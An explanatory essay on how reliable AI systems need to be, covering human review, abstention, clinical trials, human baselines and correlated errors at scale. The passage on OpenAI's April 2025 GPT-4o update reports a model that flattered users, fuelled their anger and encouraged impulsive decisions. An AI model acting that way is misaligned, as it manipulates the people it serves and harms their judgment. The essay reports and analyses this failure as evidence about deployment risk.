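Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. A person who approves an agent's output before it takes effect, as with a coding assistant, can stop some errors, but no one is there to stop them when an agent answers customers or runs a process unattended. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

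The checking formula shows how much this depends on the reviewer. Suppose a job needs a final accuracy of 99%, and reviewers never spoil a right answer:

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Lowest acceptable accuracy before checking |
|---|---|
| None (the agent works alone) | 99% |
| 44% (the experts rating videos) | 98.2% |
| 90% (the invented office workers) | 90% |

For this job, the 90% agent is acceptable only if reviewers catch nine errors in ten. If reviewers are only as good as the experts who checked the video ratings, the system must be almost as accurate as one working without review. An organisation that relaxes its requirements because "a human is in the loop" should therefore measure what share of errors that human catches. Programmers, who can run tests on the code, probably catch a much larger share than the designer does with her tax answer.

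It also helps if people know where an AI is likely to fail. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who first described the problem of paying for vigilance. They find that oversight costs less when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The steady refund agent, which fails on the same complaints every time, has this advantage over the erratic one. But people may not learn such patterns unaided. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI whose error rate was 10%, 30% or 50%. People used the AI less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

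### Abstention

The system could show people which cases to check by declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction and judge it by coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and by its accuracy on those cases. Raising the confidence the system needs before it answers lowers coverage and, if the system tends to be more confident when it is right, raises accuracy.

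Suppose 1,000 designers each ask a model a tax question, and the model would get 90% right if it answered them all. It would get 99% right of the 700 questions on which it has high confidence, 80% of the 200 with medium confidence, and 47% of the 100 with low confidence. As before, a right answer gains a designer $100 and a wrong one loses $300. The last two columns show the designers' total gain, first if those who get no answer leave out the deduction, and then if they each pay the accountant $20 instead.

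| Questions the model answers | Coverage | Accuracy when it answers | Gain if the rest leave it out | Gain if the rest pay the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 90% | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| High and medium confidence | 90% | 94.8% | $71,200 | $78,400 |
| High confidence only | 70% | 99% | $67,200 | $88,800 |
| None | 0% | – | $0 | $72,000 |

The best policy depends on the reliance threshold. Designers who would otherwise leave out the deduction have a threshold of 75%, so the medium-confidence answers are worth using. For designers with an accountant, the threshold is 93%, so the model should answer only when its confidence is high. Relying on all its answers would be worse for them than ignoring the model.

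Language models often answer when they should abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the researchers expect the model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

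Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

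They propose that each question state a confidence target t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability q of being right then expects to score

q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

which is more than zero only if q is greater than t. This is the reliance threshold again, with a gain of 1 and a loss of t/(1 − t), since

L / (G + L) = [t / (1 − t)] / [1 + t / (1 − t)] = t

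The penalty is the ratio of loss to gain. The designer loses three times as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one, so her target is 75% and the penalty is 3 points. The paper gives 2 for this target, which doesn't match its formula. The shop's penalty would be 12.5 points. Ordinary scoring has a penalty of zero, which suits only someone who loses nothing from a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm in real use, but that this is impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Their solution, which resembles Jeffrey's advice to the scientist with the vaccine, is to state the target openly in the test. A good model adjusts to whatever target it is given, so a developer could train one model for both the vet and the doctor. Their arithmetic shows that current scoring favours guessing, but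 it would take an experiment to find out how far new scoring would reduce errors in practice.

Abstention also works only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the tax model were right 90% of the time at every level of confidence. Answering only the 700 high-confidence questions would leave its accuracy at 90% and cut the gain from $60,000 to $42,000 for designers with no accountant. A user with enough past results can correct confidence ratings that overstate or understate accuracy, but can't fix ratings that fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem for the shop because some recent agents' confidence ratings predicted their failures little better than chance.

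Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 cases per 1,000.

When confidence is informative, abstention also makes human checking more effective. Of the 100 questions on which the tax model had low confidence, it would have got 53 wrong. A reviewer who receives only those questions has good reason to stay alert, and she is less likely to miss errors when they are this common (the prevalence effect). But she never sees the 700 high-confidence answers, seven of which are also wrong.

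## Is performing as well as a person enough?

The designer's accountant makes mistakes too, so it may seem unfair to ask more of a model than of her. But "as good as a person" could mean several things. The model might have to match the average person who does the job, or a careful expert. It might only have to do better than the user would without it, either by any amount or by a set margin. Suppose the average tax adviser correctly answers 90% of questions like the designer's, a careful expert correctly answers 98%, and the designer would otherwise guess and be right 60% of the time.

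| Standard | Accuracy the model needs |
|---|---|
| As good as the average adviser | 90% |
| As good as a careful expert | 98% |
| Better than the designer's guess | over 60% |
| Half as many errors as the designer's guess | 80% |

A model that is right 85% of the time is better than guessing, even by the margin in the last row, but worse than either kind of adviser. A regulator who makes one rule for everybody must compare the model with some typical person.

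### A positive balance of risks

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote such a rule for automated cars. It says the state may license them only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls "a positive balance of risks". If they meet this condition, accidents the technology can't avoid are no reason to keep them off the road. Cars must also prevent accidents wherever practically possible, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and improving the cars they have already sold. A manufacturer therefore can't leave a known fault unfixed just because its cars are still safer than human drivers.

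The rule compares expected harm, not the number of errors. Suppose the shop's clerk gets 2% of refunds wrong at an average cost of $50 per error, and the agent gets 1% wrong at an average cost of $120. The agent makes half as many mistakes but raises the expected loss per refund from $1 to $1.20.

A positive balance for the whole country can also leave many people worse off. Suppose a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes, and everyone drives the same distance. The other nine-tenths crash at 56% of the average rate, so a car that is 20% safer than the average driver would raise their risk by 44%. Total crashes would rise by 22% if only these careful drivers bought the car, and fall by 42% if only the dangerous drivers did. The commission says that programming cars to minimise the number of victims in an unavoidable crash could be justified if this "reduced the risk to every single road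 user in equal measure". If that condition were applied to licensing, a car would have to be safer than a careful driver.

*When human beings are like drunk robots* also uses the safety of human drivers as the threshold, but draws stricter conclusions from it. It argues that selling driverless cars is wrong until they exceed that threshold, and that once they pose less risk to third parties, human driving should be illegal. The commission accepts that introducing safer cars may be an ethical duty, but denies that a general gain in safety is enough to justify forcing people to use them.

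### The cost of waiting

The main argument for comparing machines with people is that demanding perfection withholds a benefit. Suppose human drivers kill 3,000 people a year in some country, and cars that are 10% safer could replace them all today. Waiting five years for cars that are 90% safer would result in 1,500 more deaths. The argument assumes that an early start wouldn't delay the better cars. If early crashes put people off automated cars altogether and delayed the better ones by more than about seven months, the early start would cause more deaths than it prevented.

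Medicine has better evidence, because researchers have randomly assigned some clinicians to get AI help and others to work without it. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. In early 2025 it gave some of them AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red warning before they continue, but they make all the decisions.

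*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Penda randomly assigned the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The paper gives the total number of visits as 39,849, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14, according to the paper. These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. Requiring the tool to be error-free would have kept it out of clinics where, without it, the panel found treatment errors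 in more than half of visits.

However, two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters, who saw only the notes. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

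A tool that prompts clinicians to write better notes could improve such ratings without improving care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested for this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan at each of 660 visits and revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician then examined the same patient and later judged both plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia showed no significant rise in the number of cases detected. The health workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer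 to the physician's.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a larger trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. From April to July 2025, the trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. However, after adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that there were five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, though the data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. Reviewers again rated the AI group's notes as better, including the diagnoses and treatment plans.

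Some patients may still have benefited a good deal. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A trial of this size can easily fail to detect a benefit to one patient in a thousand.

AI may also help more in harder cases. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed 107 past patients with suspected inherited heart disease, with or without AMIE, a medical system built on Google's Gemini. Specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. But here too, the specialists were judging written assessments, and no patient's treatment depended on the result.

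A model that outperforms doctors doesn't necessarily help them much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial with a modest gain and calls the evidence mixed.

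These results still count against waiting for AI to be perfect. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, which cost about four cents per patient and is well behind current models. The second Penda trial found no sign that the tool did harm, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. But the benefit to patients looks much smaller than the first study's error rates suggested. The trials also provide little evidence about letting a model treat patients alone, because they all compared clinicians who had AI help with clinicians who didn't.

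### How good are people?

Showing that a model matches people requires measuring how well people perform, and AI researchers have often done this badly. The "human performance" figure for ImageNet, an influential image-recognition benchmark, came from a single graduate student, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found no real evidence for many researchers' claims that the language models of its time were superhuman, but added that the available tests couldn't show that people were better, either.

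Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the papers behind 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images for *HumanVQA*. Fifty-two gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of people tested. The researchers then put 960 such questions to people under different conditions. Those who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question were right 67% of the time, compared with 81% for those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the 20 models tested beat the first group, but only six beat the second. Even the second group's scores may understate what people can do. On a test of small details in large pictures, people who couldn't zoom in scored 61% in the best condition, while the published human score is 99%.

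Better reporting would solve part of this problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. But somebody still has to choose the right people for the comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits a general comparison of human and machine abilities, but it doesn't help the designer to learn that a model answers tax law questions better than the average adult.

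People are extremely reliable at some tasks. About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If drivers make 100 decisions a mile, one decision in 10 billion is fatal, which makes drivers 99.99999999% reliable. The figure of 100 is a guess. It means one decision every 0.6 seconds at 60 miles an hour, which is plausible for small adjustments of speed and steering but far too many for choices such as whether to overtake. The fatal share would be one in 100 million at one decision a mile, and one in 100 billion at 1,000.

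A more serious flaw is that the estimate counts only decisions that kill somebody. A driver who drifts out of her lane usually gets back without hitting anything, and the estimate treats that as a success. If there is a crash of some kind about every 100,000 miles, the same 100 decisions a mile give one crash per 10 million decisions, a thousand times the rate for deaths. Comparing the ten nines of human drivers with the 97.8% that the best model scored on Humanity's First Exam would therefore compare deaths with mistakes. A fair comparison uses the same harm and the same unit for both, such as deaths per mile, and doesn't require knowing how many decisions a driver makes.

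"Human level" therefore covers a very wide range of reliability. Physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits to the Nairobi clinics where clinicians worked without AI, while American drivers travel 100 million miles per death. With the same error rate, a model could be far better than people at one job and far worse at another.

### Equal averages, different errors

People and models with similar scores often fail on different questions. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, every model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited time. Individual models missed up to 353 questions that most people got right.

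In a clinic, a tool can remove some risks while adding others. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined 1,469 records from an earlier version of AI Consult. In 118 of them, the tool helped reduce a risk present in the clinician's first notes. In 115, it recommended something potentially harmful, and 67 of those recommendations were at least partly included in the final notes. The tool therefore reduced risk more often than it added any, but in those 67 cases the patient faced a danger that came from the tool. Follow-up reviews found that none of these patients came to harm. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), which studied 736 decisions by 46 physicians about skin conditions, reports a similar mix of benefit and risk.

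*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports of the AI Consult records that "high average performance did not prevent tail harm; it obscured it". The tool's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but that average hides its harmful recommendations. Averages hide people's worst errors too. The clinicians' first notes carried a severe or life-threatening risk in 137 of the records, while reviewers had major safety concerns about 37 of the tool's responses. These findings are good reasons to publish the serious errors of both separately, but they don't show that the clinicians would have been safer without the tool.

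Another difference is that people can be questioned and held to account. If the accountant gets a deduction wrong, the designer can ask how she reached her answer, complain to her professional body or claim on her insurance. But a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.

Accountability can change how accurate a model has to be. As before, a right answer gains the designer $100 and a wrong one loses her $300. Suppose the accountant is right 98% of the time and her insurance pays the designer back $200 of each loss. Before the accountant's fee, her advice is worth an average of $96 per question. If nobody compensates the designer for a model's errors, the model has to be right 99% of the time to be worth as much, which means making half as many errors as the accountant. If its developer had to pay the same compensation, 98% would be enough. The Ethics Commission on Automated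 and Connected Driving applies this approach to cars, saying that accountability moves from the driver to the manufacturers and operators, and that liability law must reflect the change.

### Do people ask too much of machines?

Psychologists use "algorithm aversion" to mean the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than a person. In a survey, this is hard to distinguish from ordinary doubt about how well the algorithm performs. BRAVE (2019), a research project on automated driving, reviewed surveys in which most participants were concerned that self-driving cars can't drive as well as people. But someone could have this concern and still be willing to accept a car that was as safe as a human driver. To detect a double standard, researchers have to tell people how safe the car is and then ask whether they would accept it.

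Wanting a machine to be safer than a person can be reasonable. Tests of a new system may underestimate its failure rate. If an automated car's true crash rate could be 30% higher than its rate in tests, the test rate must be at least 23% below the human rate to rule out that the car is less safe than people. People have also spent their lives learning to anticipate human mistakes. A driver who sees the car ahead weaving knows to keep back, but may not know what an automated car does just before it fails. Copies of a model may also all make the same mistake, which is much less likely with separate people.

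None of this justifies permanently requiring machines to be, say, ten times safer than people. Uncertainty about the failure rate shrinks as evidence accumulates, users learn which situations cause trouble, and legislators can make somebody liable. If people still demand the same safety margin after that, the demand is probably a bias, and it does harm wherever it leaves people with a more dangerous alternative. The German commission considers scepticism about automated driving normal and says nobody should dismiss it as naive. It compares automated cars with electronically controlled lifts, which people once feared would fail. Lifts still malfunction occasionally, but they are now among the safest and most heavily used forms of mass transport.

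## Why do rare errors matter more when more people use the same system?

Comparing an AI system's error rate with a person's leaves out how many more questions the system can answer. Google's AI Overviews, short answers written by its Gemini models and shown above the links in many searches, are an example. In April 2026 the New York Times published a test of them by Oumi, an AI start-up. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the article, Oumi put 4,326 questions to Google. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, so the article concluded that it gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

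### From 9% to tens of millions an hour

The calculation is short:

5 trillion searches ÷ 8,760 hours = 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 9% = 51 million wrong answers an hour

It assumes that every search produces an Overview, and that Google gets real questions wrong as often as it gets Oumi's wrong.

Many Google searches produce no AI Overview. Pew Research Center found that 18% of the searches it studied in March 2025 produced an AI summary, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) cites estimates of 43% and 48% for July 2026. Chandler's *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (2026) gives a lower total of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour, which is what the calculation yields if half of all searches show an Overview.

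The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions for language models. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model got wrong, which raises the error rate. Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores differ by no more than about three percentage points on a smaller version whose answers Google has checked. This addresses the first complaint but not the second, since the smaller version uses the same kind of question.

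Nobody outside Google knows the error rate on real searches. The last column of this table uses an invented rate of 1%.

| Searches that show an Overview | Wrong answers an hour at 9% | Wrong answers an hour at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 5.7 million |
| 48% | 25 million | 2.7 million |
| 18% | 9 million | 1 million |

"Tens of millions" is therefore close to the top of the plausible range, but even the lowest figure is a million an hour. Some of the totals may also be too low, because Oumi graded only the answer to the question and ignored mistakes in the rest of the Overview.

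Google advises users in its fine print to double-check the answers, but that became harder between the two tests. In October, the linked pages didn't fully support 37% of the correct answers. By February the figure was 56%, and only 39% of all Overviews were both correct and fully supported. The standard was strict, since a single unsupported sentence could fail an Overview, and Oumi checked only the passages Google linked to, not whole pages. But the linked pages can still leave users unable to tell whether an answer is right. For example, Google said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, when it actually opened in 1986. Of the three pages it linked to, one didn't mention the date, one was vague about it, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years.

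### The argument that scale changes nothing

On the same figures, Google gives 520 million right answers an hour. People who favour wide use can fairly object that newspapers report the errors and leave out the benefits, which grow just as fast. If a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L and the system is right with probability q, then N uses are worth

N × [q × G − (1 − q) × L]

More use makes the total net benefit or harm larger, but can't turn one into the other. Suppose a right answer saves someone ten cents' worth of time and a wrong one costs 50 cents. At 91% accuracy, an answer is worth 4.6 cents on average, whether a thousand people ask or a billion do. The Decoder adds that Oumi didn't test whether ordinary search results, which are sometimes wrong too, would have informed people better.

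When errors are independent, their total becomes easier to predict as use grows. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses might produce no errors or three in its first 1,000 uses. In a million uses, it will produce about 1,000 errors, with a standard deviation of about 32, so a company can budget for them much as an insurer budgets for claims.

Wide use also makes more improvements worth their cost. If an error happens once in a million uses and costs someone $1,000, removing it saves a tenth of a cent per use. That is $1,000 a year for a system with a million uses a year, and $1 million a year for one with a billion. A repair that costs $100,000 makes sense only for the second system. The online shop soon had no reason to pay for further nines of reliability, but the developer whose model runs the refund agents of a million shops might have a very good one. Rare errors are therefore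 more worth fixing at scale, even if wider use makes no individual user worse off.

So a large total harm is not by itself an argument against a system. But this reasoning holds only if harms simply add up and the failure rate stays the same as use grows, and neither is always true.

### Rare disasters become near certain

If a failure has probability p on each use, independently of other uses, the chance that it happens at least once in N uses is

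1 − (1 − p)^N

For a failure that happens once in a million uses:

| Uses | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 1,000 |

A thousand wrong refunds in a billion uses do trivial harm overall, but a rare failure matters if it can do enormous harm to people who never used the system. Before releasing its most advanced models, OpenAI checks whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. If a model gave one person working instructions for a weapon, the time it had saved everyone else would not compensate the victims.

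A developer with a thousand users can reasonably hope that a one-in-a-million failure never happens. With a billion users, such a failure is nearly certain to harm some people, so the developer has to decide in advance how to find and help them.

A small percentage of ChatGPT's users is still a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so that is about 1.2 million people a week. An estimated 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though some people may be in both groups.

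These figures count people in distress, not errors, and a good response might help those people. But if the model responded badly to one in 1,000 of the people who showed signs of suicidal intent, the failure would affect only 1.5 in every million users, or 1,200 people a week. A trial with 1,000 users would probably include one or two people in this kind of distress, and would have about a 0.15% chance of including a bad response.

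OpenAI hasn't published the failure rate in actual use. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated graders rated 91% of the new GPT-5's responses acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, so multiplying the other 9% by 1.2 million people would repeat the mistake in the AI Overviews calculation.

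Even finding the relevant conversations is difficult. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in every million. A detector that is right 99% of the time, both on those messages and on all others, would correctly flag 495 of the 500. It would also wrongly flag about 10,000 other messages, so about 95% of its alarms would be false.

### Errors that everyone shares

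So far we have assumed that each user's errors are independent of everyone else's. But millions of people use copies of the same model, and a fault in it can affect all of them. Suppose again that a million people each use a system once, with a failure rate of one in 1,000. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the average is still 1,000 errors, but there is a 99.9% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 0.1% chance that all million do.

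Most real cases fall in between. If the errors of any two users have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total, which measures how far it typically strays from the average, is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

| Correlation | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 3,160 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 31,600 |

A correlation of 0.01 between users' errors, far too small for any two users to notice, makes the total number of errors a hundred times more variable. There would usually be few errors, but occasionally many thousands.

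*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that OpenAI made in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which made it too eager to please. The model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company's tests had looked good and a small group of trial users had liked the update, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and began to withdraw it on Monday. The same fault was present in every conversation for several days, although not every conversation went badly.

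### Would another model make the same mistake?

Checking one model's answers against another company's model can protect users only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company has disclosed a connection.

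Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but provide less protection when one of them is wrong.

Comparing models with random choice makes their agreement look more surprising than it is, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some questions are harder. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two sets of answers and allowed for how hard each option was to judge correctly. Much of the unexplained agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models now agreed slightly less than expected. But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, and if every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors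 appeared unrelated, and similarities emerged only after they added other companies' models. They couldn't determine whether the models agreed because the questions were hard or because they shared blind spots.

If two models are each right 90% of the time, both will be wrong on 1% of questions if they fail independently, and on 10% if they fail on the same questions. They may fail together because the questions are hard or because the models share a weakness. The cause hardly matters to the designer with the tax question, but it matters more to someone looking for a remedy. A wider variety of models would help with a shared weakness, while a question that is hard for every model calls for an expert.

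Studies of computer code suggest that comparing several AI-written versions of a program reduces errors, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote on each result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 48 programs written by AI agents failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Majority votes among three programs were still more reliable than single programs on average. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems. Groups of three versions achieved 43% of the improvement that independence would have given, and less than 30% when all three came from the same model. A second model is therefore worth consulting, but its agreement is weaker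 evidence than independent confirmation would be.

Forecasts appear to be even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so averaging the three forecasts removes only about 15% of the variance in their errors, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. This correlation exaggerates how much the models have in common, because two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

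### When every decision-maker uses the same model

Sharing a system can do harm even if the system never malfunctions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that ranks applicants more accurately than either recruiter. Each may do better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both use it, the second firm to hire takes the next name on the same list, and no one reassesses a good applicant whom the algorithm ranked too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the two firms can end up with worse employees on average than if both had kept their recruiters.

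A hiring algorithm can become less valuable to each of two firms when the other adopts it, which contradicts the claim that scale is neutral. The effect may be small, though. The loss is about 4% in one example with three applicants. It disappears if the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, and it never occurs under one standard model of ranking errors.

Applicants face a different risk, which is that the same people get a bad result from every system. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this outcome homogenization and measures it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three would be expected to fail one person in 1,000. If all three actually fail one in 100, the score is 10.

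In experiments with census and credit data, models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different examples from the same source. The two groups had almost identical error rates, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on a shared foundation model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch.

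Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random, though some of those applicants were probably unsuitable. When the researchers fixed the number of jobs, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if all the firms used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. The firms made their best hires when they used the newest models, which made similar errors but were more accurate.

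Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the dangers are overstated. If there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten will be left without one however many algorithms the firms use. They also argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when it comes from a single algorithm than when it results from many interacting. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

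These are good replies about jobs, but they don't apply to tax advice. When one applicant is rejected, another can get the job, but the designer's wrong tax answer doesn't help anyone else get a correct one. Any number of people can get the same wrong answer at once.

A shared system is also a more attractive target, because fooling it can mislead many people who would be harder to fool separately. Thomas Germain, a podcast host at the BBC, wrote a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that didn't exist. A day later, Google was naming him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists.

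### One repair for everyone

When many people use the same AI model, its developer can correct an error for all of them by changing the model once. If a million accountants misunderstood a rule, somebody would have to reach each of them. OpenAI estimates that its 2025 changes reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65%, and users did not have to do anything to get the improvement. Fully withdrawing the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o took about 24 hours.

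This is an advantage over human experts, and it grows with the number of users, but somebody has to notice the fault first. A fault that affects a million conversations an hour will have affected 96 million after four days, and withdrawing the model doesn't undo the decisions people made in the meantime. Updates can also introduce faults. The faulty version of GPT-4o was an update that OpenAI expected to be an improvement.

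### When errors outrun repairs

Errors do less harm if someone corrects them, but the people who do that have limited time. Suppose a payment company runs refund agents for many shops. The agents get one in 1,000 refunds wrong, and the company's staff can correct 2,000 errors a month.

| Refunds a month | Errors | Errors left uncorrected | Uncorrected errors per million refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
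| 1 million | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 million | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 8,000 | 800 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 98,000 | 980 |

The agents are equally accurate in every row, but each refund is riskier in the last two. The company can prevent this by hiring more staff as its income grows, so that growth no longer makes each refund riskier. That is harder when someone else has to correct the errors. If a chatbot's bad tax advice doubles the number of wrong returns, the tax office has to correct them but gets no share of the developer's revenue.

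Shared errors are the hardest to staff for. A team that can correct 2,000 errors a month can easily handle a total of 1,000, give or take 32. If a million errors occurred together, the same team would need more than 41 years to correct them, unless they were so alike that it could reverse them all at once.

People also have to notice an error before they can correct it, and they often notice errors by comparing sources. If the designer's friend and her accountant both ask the same model, their agreement is very weak evidence that the answer is right. The Decoder argues that AI Overviews also weaken other sources by answering questions without sending readers to the websites that supplied the information. Oumi cites a study in which visits to media sites fell by more than half between early 2024 and early 2026. Google has consistently denied that Overviews reduce traffic, and the fall could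 have several causes.

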